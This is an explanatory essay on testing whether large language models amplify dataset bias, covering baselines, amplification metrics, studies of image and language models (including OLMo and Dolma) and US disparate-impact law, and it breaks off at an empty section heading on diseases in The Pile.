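# Do Large Language Models Amplify Dataset Bias? How to Test the Claim, and What Hiring and Credit Cases Show

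## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between how a dataset represents groups or opinions and a stated reference, such as a country's population. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text that contain far more writing by and about some people than others. Few researchers dispute this imbalance, but they disagree about whether the models copy, enlarge or shrink it. "AI amplifies bias" is the usual shorthand for the view that models enlarge it, and people apply the phrase to systems that sort job applicants, assess borrowers and answer everyday questions. Two frequent examples are Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool and the complaints about the Apple Card, though nobody has shown that either involved a large language model.

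### How a language model is made

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system that learns to predict how likely a piece of text is, given the text around it. These pieces, called tokens, are usually words or parts of words. Developers take most of the text a model learns from, called its corpus, from the web. For its 2020 model GPT-3, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering cut that to 570 gigabytes, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). OpenAI then added books, English Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to.

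During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty. Suppose that sentences about surgeons in the corpus continue with "he" 80% of the time and with "she" 20%. If the model gives "he" a probability of *q*, its average penalty is −0.8 log *q* − 0.2 log(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0.8. Raising *q* to 0.95 would increase the average from about 0.50 to 0.64. This stage of training therefore pulls a model towards matching the proportions in its text. Real models only approximate those proportions, and they must also estimate probabilities for combinations of words that the corpus rarely contains, so they can overstate or understate a skew.

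The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on example answers, human judgements of which answer is better, or tasks that a program can grade. The model is no longer trained to match the frequencies in web text, and whether the new targets favour majority views is a separate question.

A finished model only produces probabilities, and other software uses them to choose each token. If that software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the surgeon is "he" in about 80 stories out of 100. If it always picks the most probable token, the surgeon is "he" in all 100. The model's probabilities match the corpus in both cases, but always picking the most probable token makes the output far more lopsided than the corpus.

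### Amplification compared with what

Strictly, a model amplifies bias when its output shows a larger imbalance than the baseline, meaning whatever the output is compared with. If the imbalance is about the same size, the model reflects the baseline. The imbalance can also be smaller or run in the opposite direction. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 stories about surgeons, and 75% of the surgeons are men. We can't tell from that figure alone which of these has happened, because we haven't chosen a baseline.

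| Baseline (invented figures) | Men among surgeons | The chatbot's 75% is |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 80% | a reduction |
| Stories by human writers given the same prompt | 75% | a reflection |
| Surgeons at work in the country | 70% | an amplification |
| Equal treatment | 50% | an amplification |

The stories are the same in every row. A newspaper could report that the chatbot exaggerates how male surgery is, the developer could reply that it is less skewed than the text it learned from, and both would be right. Somebody worried about accuracy will want the workforce figure, while somebody looking for a cause will want the training text. (Turning the gap into a single number involves further choices.)

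Some imbalances have no counterpart in the baseline. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) examines how models can become biased even when the human preferences in their training data are not. One way is faulty mimicry, in which a model infers a preference from behaviour that has no logical connection to one. Models also copied loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, even when the material described it as a bias. When the prompt contained a detailed scientific report, the size of the effect in the report predicted its size in the model's choices. A bias from faulty mimicry is new rather than amplified, so removing biased preferences from the training text would not eliminate it.

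Writers also use "amplify" to mean that a bias reaches more people. The review *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes a model that absorbs the opinions in its data and reflects them in its answers, which "might amplify stereotypes and discrimination" for the user. Even a model that reproduced those opinions exactly could do this, because so many people read its answers. This worry is reasonable, but it concerns how many people encounter an imbalance, not how large the imbalance is.

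To show amplification in the strict sense, a researcher must measure the same thing on the same scale in both the baseline and the output. Getting comparable measurements is difficult. Dodge and colleagues studied C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl with about 156 billion tokens, and UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on a model trained on C4. They asked UnifiedQA 294,000 questions that required it to choose between two people of different ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver. Its answers clearly favoured Jewish people and disfavoured Arab people. In C4 itself, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab".

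So the model and the text are biased in the same direction. But a share of forced choices and a share of positive words are different quantities, so comparing them cannot show whether the model reproduces the text's bias or amplifies it. Dodge and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link between the text and the model's answers.

### The argument of 2021

Bender and colleagues made the best-known early case that language models would amplify bias. Their paper introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Its argument about bias traces how text gets from a person into a corpus.

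Young people and people in rich countries are online more than others, so they write more of the web. Developers then collect training data from only some parts of it. GPT-2's training data came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 Pew Research Center survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors have found that between 8.8% and 15% are women or girls. Moderation can also push people out. Bender and colleagues cite research on Twitter users who received death threats and had their own accounts suspended while the senders kept theirs. Some people publish elsewhere, such as older adults who blog about ageism, but fewer sites link to their blogs, so a web crawler is less likely to find them.

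Developers then filter the text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 kept web pages that resembled Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and books. The makers of C4 removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly related to sex, and Bender and colleagues expected this to remove pages written by and for LGBTQ people. They argue that dominant views are more likely to survive at each step. As a result, white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the corpus than in the population, which sets models up to amplify them.

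Bender and colleagues had survey figures for who contributes, and they could point to the blocklist itself. They inferred what gets written from who writes it, which is weaker support. Two thirds of Reddit's American users are men, but that figure doesn't measure how often misogyny appears on the pages they link to. The nearest thing to a count in the paper is a citation for 63,000 documents from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training data, with no population figure to compare it with. Bender and colleagues acknowledged that what else the GPT-3 filter had removed was "unmeasured (and thus unknown)".

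They wrote that they "foresee" models reproducing and even amplifying the biases in their input, and they cited one source. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe that source as showing that models like GPT-3 can produce highly toxic sentences from harmless prompts. This establishes that models produce toxic text, but not that toxicity is more frequent in their output than in their training text.

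Within about a year, measurements of the filters supported much of what Bender and colleagues had suspected. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist and found that the blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A statistical model built on tweets sorted the documents by dialect, so these figures are estimates about language, not about authors. Only 31% of the removed documents they sampled fell into groups with largely sexual content.

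Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to papers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Among opinion pieces, it also scored one wholly about Trump and the presidential election 35 percentage points above one about food, and using the first or second person lowered the score by about five points. The newspapers were not a random sample of American schools, but the pattern fits the finding in *AboutMe* (2024) that other filters removed web text about different occupations at different rates.

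Counts now support the claim that developers' corpora over-represent some voices, at least for these datasets. But they don't measure amplification, because they cover only the corpora and not the model's output.

### "Not just mirrors but amplifiers"

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that models are "not just mirrors but amplifiers of bias", and that studies typically find larger effects in models than in the training data and the humans who produced it. They are responding to a common defence, that models merely mirror their data and that cleaner data would solve the problem. They add that models also acquire new biases, such as a preference for text written by language models over text written by people, and that many biases have grown from one generation of models to the next.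 On their account, training on human preferences teaches a model to give the unbiased answer when asked directly, but the underlying association still shapes its decisions.

This is a commentary with no new data, so its claim about amplification depends on the five studies it cites. Judging by their titles, they cover dialect, faces, cognitive dissonance, moral decisions and image generators (which are not language models). Elsewhere in the commentary, Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite the work on dissonance and moral decisions for effects that are often exaggerated "relative to human data", and they compare the dialect results with what people today are willing to say. These comparisons are with people, not with the training text. A model can be more biased than the volunteers in a psychology experiment and still less biased than the text it learned from, as the invented chatbot was.

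They also remark that nearly all the research they review came from people outside the major AI companies who had no access to training data. That makes it hard to see how much of it could have measured exaggeration relative to that data. They may turn out to be right about both baselines, but a claim about people and a claim about training text are two claims, and here they share five citations. (Lehr discloses equity in Cangrade, a company involved in debiasing machine learning models, which he says did not fund the work and is not expected to profit from it.)

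### Opinions, stereotypes and decisions

The word "bias" means different things in these papers. A model can favour majority opinions, for example by giving the most popular survey answer every time someone asks about a tax. It can produce stereotypes about groups, for example by writing surgeons as men and nurses as women. It can also make unequal decisions about people, for example by recommending one of two equally qualified applicants because of their name. Evidence that a model has one of these biases is not evidence that it has another.

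Suppose 60% of a country supports some policy and a model endorses it in 95% of its answers. The model has amplified a majority opinion, but it may not have stereotyped anyone. The majority opinion may even be that discrimination is wrong. The "dominant" views that worried Bender and colleagues are also not always majority views. They object partly that racist and misogynistic views are more common on the web than in the population, and a model that leaned heavily towards the most common opinion could well suppress those views.

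A model's stated attitudes are a poor guide to its decisions, so the decisions themselves have to be tested. Marin-Llobet and colleagues report research on models that gave favorable descriptions of African Americans when asked about them directly. Yet several widely used models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death than speakers of Standard American English who said the same things. A test that only asked direct questions would have missed this bias. A test based on stories could make the opposite error, because a model that writes stereotyped stories may still rank applicants fairly when a CV supplies the facts that a story prompt leaves to the model.

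### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law has two concepts of discrimination in decisions about people. One is disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. For example, an employer might reject a woman because of her sex and interview a man with the same CV.

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied the idea to an employer that required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, neither of which was significantly related to job performance.

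Neither concept depends on amplification. A hiring model that reproduced an employer's discriminatory record without amplifying it could still put the employer in breach of the law. In a disparate-impact case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on job discrimination, the plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can reply that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. A gap between groups in a model's recommendations is relevant mainly to the first step.

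The reach of disparate impact is now in dispute. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argues that the concept covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It points out that Title VII forbids discrimination "because of" race or sex, and argues that employers will start deciding by race to avoid lawsuits over unequal outcomes. The Supreme Court in *Griggs* had read the statute as aimed at the consequences of employment practices and not simply at motives, and Congress wrote the disparate-impact steps into it in 1991. The Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. For credit, the Consumer Financial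 Protection Bureau has gone further, issuing a rule, effective July 21, 2026, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

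## Choosing a baseline and measuring amplification

To measure amplification, researchers choose an attribute, such as gender, and a task, such as describing someone who does a particular job. They measure the imbalance in the baseline, such as the share of women among the surgeons in the training text, and then measure the imbalance in the model's output by the same rule. They subtract the first from the second and estimate how much of the difference could be due to chance. Most of the difficulty is in applying the same rule to both, but researchers also disagree about how to treat negative differences.

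### Averages with and without signs

The simplest score is the mean difference between the output's share and the data's share. If *d*ᵢ is women's share of the people in occupation *i* in the data, *m*ᵢ is their share in the output, and there are *n* occupations, then

mean difference = (1/*n*) Σ (*m*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ).

A positive score means that the output contains more women than the data. It doesn't always mean more bias, because extra women increase the imbalance among nurses but reduce it among surgeons. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used this formula to compare the open language model OLMo with its training text. They defined positive scores as amplification, although a small positive score for a male-dominated job means that the imbalance is smaller in the output than in the data.

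Another approach measures how far each set of shares lies from a reference distribution, such as an even split. Total variation distance adds up the gaps between two distributions, ignoring their signs, and halves the sum:

TVD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*g*) − *Q*(*g*)|,

where *P*(*g*) and *Q*(*g*) are the shares of group *g*. With two groups this is just the gap in one group's share, so an occupation with 20% women is 30 percentage points from an even split. Subtracting the data's distance from the output's distance gives a score that is positive when the imbalance has grown, whichever group it favours.

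The two scores can disagree completely, as these invented figures show.

| Occupation | Women in data | Women in output | Change in women's share | Distance from 50%, data | Distance from 50%, output | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 20% | 10% | −10 | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| Nurse | 90% | 96% | +6 | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| Journalist | 40% | 44% | +4 | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 0 | 26.7 | 30.7 | +4 |

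The model has made surgeons more male and nurses more female than they are in its data, and the average distance has grown by 4 points. The mean difference is still zero, so a researcher who reported only that would wrongly conclude that the model reproduces its data.

This kind of cancelling also happens in experiments. Dora Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, trained an image model whose scores on two attributes were 0.61 and −0.60, so the standard average was about zero. They propose averaging the absolute size of every change instead. In the table, that would give 6.7 points, which counts the journalists as a problem even though their imbalance shrank. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, object that a score built from absolute changes can never show a reduction. It seems best to publish the rows, or at least one signed score and one absolute score. *BIASEDTALES-ML*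 (2026), a collection of model-written stories in several languages, includes both a ratio that shows which gender a word leans towards and a distance that ignores direction.

Neither average handles a reversal well. If women are 40% of journalists in the data and 60% in the output, both figures are 10 points from an even split, so the score is zero. Some researchers drop such cases. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026), which examines a language model for medical notes, uses the term "bias amplification" only for findings where the model and its corpus point in different directions. Two papers can therefore both report amplification but count entirely different kinds of cases.

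### How much could be chance

If each share in the table comes from 500 passages or stories, the 95% margin of error on a change is 1.96 × √(*d*(1 − *d*)/500 + *m*(1 − *m*)/500), or about 4.4 points for surgeons, 3.1 for nurses and 6.1 for journalists. The changes for surgeons and nurses are probably real, but the change for journalists may not be.

Unsigned scores need more care, because chance alone makes them positive. Even if a model matched the data on journalists perfectly, two samples of 500 would differ by about 2.5 points on average. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to requests that would shift power, faces this problem when it compares refusal rates across eight languages, since some language always has the highest rate. It therefore shuffles the data to break the link between refusals and languages, which shows how large a range chance would produce. *Lost in Translation*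 (2026) also subtracts a "noise floor" from each model's bias gap, and calculates an interval around the result by repeatedly resampling the test items.

These methods account for chance in sampling but not in training. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, trained three designs of image classifier five times each, changing only the random starting point. The designs kept the same order for accuracy, but their intervals for amplification overlapped too much to rank them. Of the 48 recent fairness papers they checked, 25 gave no error bars for a fairness measure. Few developers could afford to train a large language model five times to get an error bar, so a result from one model may partly reflect chance in its training run.

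### The cooking images

The best-known measurement of amplification comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), in which Jieyu Zhao, Wang and colleagues studied software that labels what is happening in a photo and who is doing it. They trained the software on imSitu, a dataset where a photo of a woman at a stove might carry the labels "cooking" and "woman", and then ran it on new photos. Women were 67% of the cooks in the training labels and 84% in the software's predictions.

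The paper's abstract describes this as a disparity that grew from 33% to 68%. Those figures are gaps between women and men, so they count the same 17-point rise twice, once as a gain for women and once as a loss for men. Both versions are correct, but the gap makes the change sound much larger, and readers need to know which measure is used when they compare the result with other studies.

The score for each activity is the change in the share of whichever sex was already in the majority. The average was 5.0 points over 212 activities and 3.6 points over 66 kinds of object in a second dataset, COCO. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, but the heavily skewed ones tended to become more skewed. The average rise was 7.2 points for activities where one sex made up more than 70% of the training examples.

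Wang and Russakovsky re-examined the COCO predictions and found faults in the 2017 score. Men appear in about 71% of all the pictures but only 56% of those with ovens, so ovens are associated with women. The score treats ovens as biased towards men because men appear in more than half of the oven pictures. When the model cut men's share of those pictures by 10 points, it strengthened the association with women, but the score counted the change as a reduction in bias.

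They also noticed that the model labelled people as men 75.6% of the time, while the true figure was 71.2%. Moving the cut-off for the label "man" until the totals matched reduced the average amplification on the test images from 0.040 to 0.001, without retraining the model. Some individual changes may still cancel out in that average, as they do in the table above, but nearly all of the average amplification came from the last step, which turns scores into labels. Language models have a similar last step, in which software picks the next word, and a study that doesn't report that software's settings leaves out a possible cause of amplification.

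### Which way the influence runs

A rise in the number of women labelled as cooks has two possible causes. The model may assume that women are cooking, or it may assume that people who are cooking are women. Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure separates them. Write *A* for the group, *T* for the task, and a vertical bar for "given". For each pair of a group and a task, the change Δ is

- from group to task (*A*→*T*): *P*(model predicts *T* | *A*) − *P*(*T* | *A*)
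- from task to group (*T*→*A*): *P*(model predicts *A* | *T*) − *P*(*A* | *T*)

The score for each direction is (1/*N*) Σ *s*Δ, where *N* is the number of pairs. The sign *s* is +1 if the group and the task occur together in the data more often than they would by chance (*P*(*A*, *T*) > *P*(*A*)*P*(*T*)), and −1 otherwise. This comparison with chance fixes the oven problem.

Suppose 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men are painting, and a model labels 36 of the women and 6 of the men as painting. For women, Δ is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, and *s* is +1, so they contribute +0.15. For men, Δ is 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10, but *s* is −1, so they contribute +0.10. The group-to-task score is the average of these contributions, 0.125. Both errors count as amplification because they make painting look more female than it is.

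Measuring each direction of amplification separately can change the diagnosis. In COCO, men made up 70% of the people shown with keyboards in the data but 83% in the model's predictions. Yet Wang and Russakovsky found that the model predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men. In pictures that contained a keyboard, it labelled 78% of the people as men, when 70% were. The error came from how the model assigned gender, so a better keyboard detector would not have helped.

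But counting labels can miss bias that involves unlabelled features. Tokas and colleagues imagine a dataset in which exactly half the cooks are women, but most of the women wear hairnets and most of the men don't. If nobody has labelled the hairnets, the counts show no bias to amplify, but a model can still learn to connect hairnets, cooking and women. They instead train a second, small model to guess the task from the group, first on the true labels and then on the main model's predictions. If the guesses are more accurate on the predictions, the main model has strengthened the link between group and task.

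### The same answers against four baselines

Unlike a photograph of somebody cooking, a sentence with a missing pronoun often has no correct label, so the researcher has to decide what proportion of each pronoun would be right. Wang and Russakovsky used FitBERT, a fill-in-the-blank tool built on the early language model BERT, to test how much this decision matters. They measured how strongly occupations influenced its choice of pronoun and scored the same answers against four baselines.

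| Baseline | Amplification score |
|---|---|
| "He" and "she" equally often | 0.137 ± 0.023 |
| "He", "she" and "they" equally often | 0.091 ± 0.015 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.037 ± 0.031 |
| US workforce, 2016 | −0.125 ± 0.003 |

Depending on the row, FitBERT amplifies bias strongly, slightly, or not at all. Only the Wikipedia row is relevant to whether the model enlarged the skew in its training text, and Wikipedia was only part of that text. The lower end of that row's interval is barely above zero.

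A model can also be unfair despite a low amplification score. Wang and Russakovsky also scored COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. It showed almost no amplification at nearly every cut-off, but the share of people it wrongly classed as high risk differed greatly between the two racial groups compared.

### When classifiers amplify

Training rewards a model for matching its data, so it is odd that a model would amplify the bias in that data. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) built an artificial case they could fully control. They sorted small pictures of clothes, animals and other things into two arbitrary classes, then created two groups by turning some of the pictures into negatives. Making more negatives in one class than in the other let them set the strength of the link between group and class.

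The models consistently exaggerated the link when it was partial, and generally did so more as it grew stronger. They could not amplify it when there was no link or the link was already perfect.

Amplification depended mostly on whether the group was easier to recognise than the class. A negative image is very easy to spot, so the models relied heavily on that cue early in training, and amplification was high. It fell as they learned to recognise the objects themselves. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, making the group harder to recognise than the class, the models at first understated the bias. In another experiment, they blended a picture that showed the class with one that showed the group. Amplification became positive only when the group picture dominated the blend.

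Models with very little or a great deal of capacity amplified bias more than those in between. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. Overconfidence, where a model's probabilities are higher than its accuracy justifies, was only weakly related to amplification.

This could plausibly explain part of the 2017 result. On the standard measure for imSitu, the software was right only about 24% of the time, and a model that can't recognize the activity in a picture may rely more on who is in it. The same mechanism would be a concern in recruitment, where a model can read a name more easily than it can assess competence. But Hall and colleagues tested only image classifiers with two classes and two groups, and they list language modelling among the topics that still need study.

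### Prompts that do not match the training data

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, show most clearly how a mismatch can create apparent amplification. They studied the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion and LAION, the public collection of captioned images it was trained on. For each of 62 occupations, they compared the percentage of women in training images whose captions mentioned the job with the percentage in images the model generated from short prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They measured amplification as how much further the generated percentage was from 50% than the training percentage was, and excluded occupations where the majority sex differed between the training and generated images.

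On average, the imbalance grew by 12.57 points. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% in the generated ones.

But captions differ from prompts. More than half the captions stated the person's gender, which the prompts never did. Captions did so most often when the gender was unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, but only 30% of those for male mechanics. Among the images of engineers whose captions had no gender words, about 10% of the people shown were women, the same as in the generated images. A job title could also change meaning. In the captions, "president" was often the head of a company or a sports team, while the model usually drew a national leader.

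Seshadri and colleagues closed the gap in stages.

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates amplification because some captions specify gender, as in "female mechanic", and the model's images matched the stated gender about 98% of the time. When Seshadri and colleagues looked only at captions without gender words, again using them as prompts, amplification was 2.05 points. This is a fairer estimate, and still about a sixth of the original figure. The wording of the prompt also mattered. With similar captions and no gender words, amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for "A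 portrait photo of". Only the second figure is too large to be chance.

So most of the apparent amplification came from comparing prompts with captions that were written differently. Real users also write short prompts, so someone who types "engineer" may still get nine men out of ten. But accounting for the mismatch helps identify the cause, which determines the remedy. If the model mostly reproduces the pattern in training images whose captions resemble the prompt, changing the captions may do more good than changing the model.

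A later paper on the same family of data, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), also finds a close link between data and model. It reports that a straight-line fit, based on how often gender in the images coincides with particular terms in the text, predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. But a close fit can't rule out amplification. A model that doubled every deviation from an even split would still fit a straight line perfectly, and the amplification would show up in the line's slope.

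Researchers can make the same mistake with language models. A corpus contains phrases like "the female surgeon", which writers use because they expect readers to picture a man. If a researcher includes sentences with such phrases in the baseline but prompts the model with "The surgeon", the baseline will look more balanced by gender than the text that resembles the prompt.

### Word lists and discarded answers

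Researchers usually rely on word lists to count gender in millions of texts. Thaler and colleagues used one list of male words and one of female words. They classed a response as gendered if it contained words from only one list, and discarded the rest.

That rule can distort a comparison. A story about a surgeon and her husband counts as mixed and is dropped, because "husband" is on the male list. Thaler and colleagues did not apply quite the same rule to the training text as to the stories. They counted words in the training text sentence by sentence, so a sentence with "she" still counted even if the next one contained "his". They also had to give the base model unfinished sentences and the assistant models questions, which makes it harder to attribute the differences between those models to training alone.

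Discarding neutral answers can hide most of what a model does. Suppose that, out of 1,000 stories about surgeons, 800 never reveal the surgeon's gender, 150 are about men and 50 are about women. Without the neutral stories, the reported figure is 75% men, but only 15% of all the stories are about men. Another model might write 750 stories about men and 250 about women and get the same score. Using only a list for men and a list for women also leaves out people who are neither, as well as the singular "they". In the FitBERT test, adding "they" to the equal-shares baseline cut the score by a third, even though the answers didn't change.

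Refusals pose the same problem, and the solution is simple. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) leaves refusals and unclear answers out of its bias scores but reports how often they occurred. Readers can then check whether a model refuses more often when a report mentions someone's race or religion.

### When the test sentence is the problem

Many bias tests fill a gap in a sentence with the names of different groups and check whether the model's response changes. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) had models classify such sentences as positive, neutral or negative. One neutral example was "A {race} cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics". They used six racial groups, three sets of templates and models from several families.

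Most of the models looked biased against White people. On the first set of templates, they misread positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the person was White than they did, on average, for the other groups. Similar patterns appeared on the other two sets and in models that were prompted directly instead of trained for the task.

Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that this is real prejudice. Linguists use the term markedness for the habit of stating a trait only when it departs from what people assume. American writers mention that a president is Black but seldom that a president is White. "A White cartoonist" is therefore an unusual phrase, and models may handle it badly because it is unusual. This explanation is a conjecture, and testing it properly would require training a model from scratch on text that states everyone's race consistently. The same results could also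 arise if writers who specify "White" are often writing about racism and the model has correctly learned that association.

Either way, the score does not measure how a model treats White people whose race is unstated, as it usually is in text. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest testing "a CEO" alongside "a White CEO", or using real texts by writers who have identified their own race. Résumé audits use names to signal race instead of stating it, but a name can also suggest age and class.

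The format of the question can matter as much as its wording. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tests how models rate the writers of tweets in Standard American English and African American English. The gap between the ratings is larger when a model sees the two tweets together than when it rates them one at a time. "Amplifies" here is relative to another baseline, the same model rating one tweet at a time.

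Artificial sentences can still be useful. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, inserted the names of politicians, countries and companies into synthetic texts and found the same patterns of bias as in natural ones. They checked this before using the synthetic texts for an audit of 1.9 billion data points. A researcher who uses templates for race or gender can run the same check on a smaller scale.

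## Tracing bias from the training text to the output

Few companies publish the text their models learned from, so outsiders can rarely compare a model's output with it. One exception is OLMo 7B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on 2.46 trillion tokens of a public corpus called Dolma. The institute also released two assistants built on it. Thaler and colleagues used all three models to follow one bias, the tendency to associate particular jobs with men or women, from the corpus through each stage of training.

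### From Dolma to OLMo

For each of 220 occupations, the study sampled 100,000 Dolma documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that named the occupation. Three models then wrote about each occupation: the base model, a model with supervised tuning on example answers, and a model with preference tuning on top of that. Each model received 23 prompts per occupation under four sampling settings and wrote 50 texts for each combination, for a total of just over three million texts across the three models.

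The occupations in Dolma skew heavily male. Only 28 of them appear more often with female words than with male ones, and homemaker has the highest female share, at 84.8%. Women's share is generally lower than in US workforce statistics.

| Text | Average distance from an even split | Average change in women's share from Dolma (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | – |
| OLMo 7B, base model | 0.35 | −8.5 |
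| After supervised tuning | 0.21 | +10.5 |
| After preference tuning | 0.25 | +27.1 |

The base model wrote about women even less than Dolma does, and its average distance from an even split was 10 points greater. Supervised tuning brought the output closer to even than Dolma is. After preference tuning, the distance was 0.25, the same as Dolma's, but it came mostly from having too many women rather than too few. The scores match because they measure the size of the imbalance and not its direction.

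Architecture and engineering jobs show this clearly. Women have about 19% of the gendered mentions in Dolma, 12% in the base model's texts and 70% in the preference-tuned model's. Somebody who compared only the two averages would conclude that the final model reproduces its corpus, when it has in fact moved women's share by 27 points. (The supervised model's published scores for these jobs don't fit together so well. Its distance of 0.01 implies about 50% women, but adding its reported change of 20.7 points to Dolma's 19% gives only 40%.)

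Preference tuning raised women's share by about 50 percentage points in engineering and the sciences but by only 10 in construction, where it reached roughly a quarter. In cleaning jobs it reached about 83%. The final model now writes most engineers as women, but it still writes most builders as men and most cleaners as women.

In the paper, the base model amplified biases in the training data, but the two tuned models reduced them overall. The abstract's statement that these biases "are amplified in the model generations" therefore describes only the base model, while nearly everyone who talks to a chatbot uses a tuned one.

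### How much of the change comes from the method

Some of the difference between the base and tuned models may come from their prompts. The base model continued openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", while the tuned models answered requests, such as one to describe a person who would be a good fit for the job. Whatever its training, a model might well choose a woman more often when asked for a good candidate than when continuing a story. Thaler and colleagues could have checked this by giving the unfinished sentences to the tuned models too.

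But the prompts can't explain the whole result, because both tuned models received the same requests and women's share was about 17 points higher after preference tuning than after supervised tuning alone. That difference is the paper's best evidence that a particular stage of training changed the output.

A difference in counting also weakens the comparison between Dolma and the base model. The paper counts Dolma sentence by sentence, but for the model it discards whole texts that contain both male and female words, which can enlarge an imbalance by itself. Suppose that three quarters of the people mentioned in connection with a job are men, and that each text mentions two people whose genders are unrelated. Both are men in 56% of the texts and both are women in 6%. The rule discards the rest, so men make up 90% of the people in the remaining texts. The effect is weaker in real texts, which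 often refer to one person repeatedly, but it still pushes towards the result that the paper reports.

The word lists may bias the comparison in the same direction. The male list includes "male" and "man", so "a male nurse" counts as male. Such phrases can make Dolma look more balanced than the text that resembles the prompts, as they did with the image captions that Seshadri and colleagues studied.

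Thaler and colleagues also report that the prompts and sampling settings explain less than 3% of the variation in women's share. These choices could still have a sizable effect, because most of the variation comes from the jobs themselves. If women's share varied between jobs with a standard deviation of 20 points, two settings that differed by 6 points on average would explain only about 2% of the variation, yet 6 points is most of the base model's 8.5-point shift. One of the four settings sampled words in proportion to the model's own probabilities, so separate results for that setting would be more informative than the average of all four.

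There is good evidence that the base model absorbed Dolma's skew, but weaker evidence that it enlarged that skew. A cleaner test would cut real Dolma passages off just before the first pronoun, let the base model continue them, and compare its pronouns with those in the original passages.

The tuning data offer a partial explanation for the reversal. In the supervised tuning examples, 61% of gendered mentions were male, a smaller male skew than in Dolma. The preference data consisted of pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected. Both sets leaned towards men, with an average gender imbalance of 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones.

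The final model wrote about women more often than any of the datasets it learned from, and imitation alone can't produce that. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the rejected answers, which were more stereotyped, pushed the model away from stereotypes. This is plausible because preference tuning rewards the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, which can make a model less stereotyped than either. But nobody retrained the model on pairs with equally stereotyped answers to see whether the effect disappeared.

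### Diseases in The Pile

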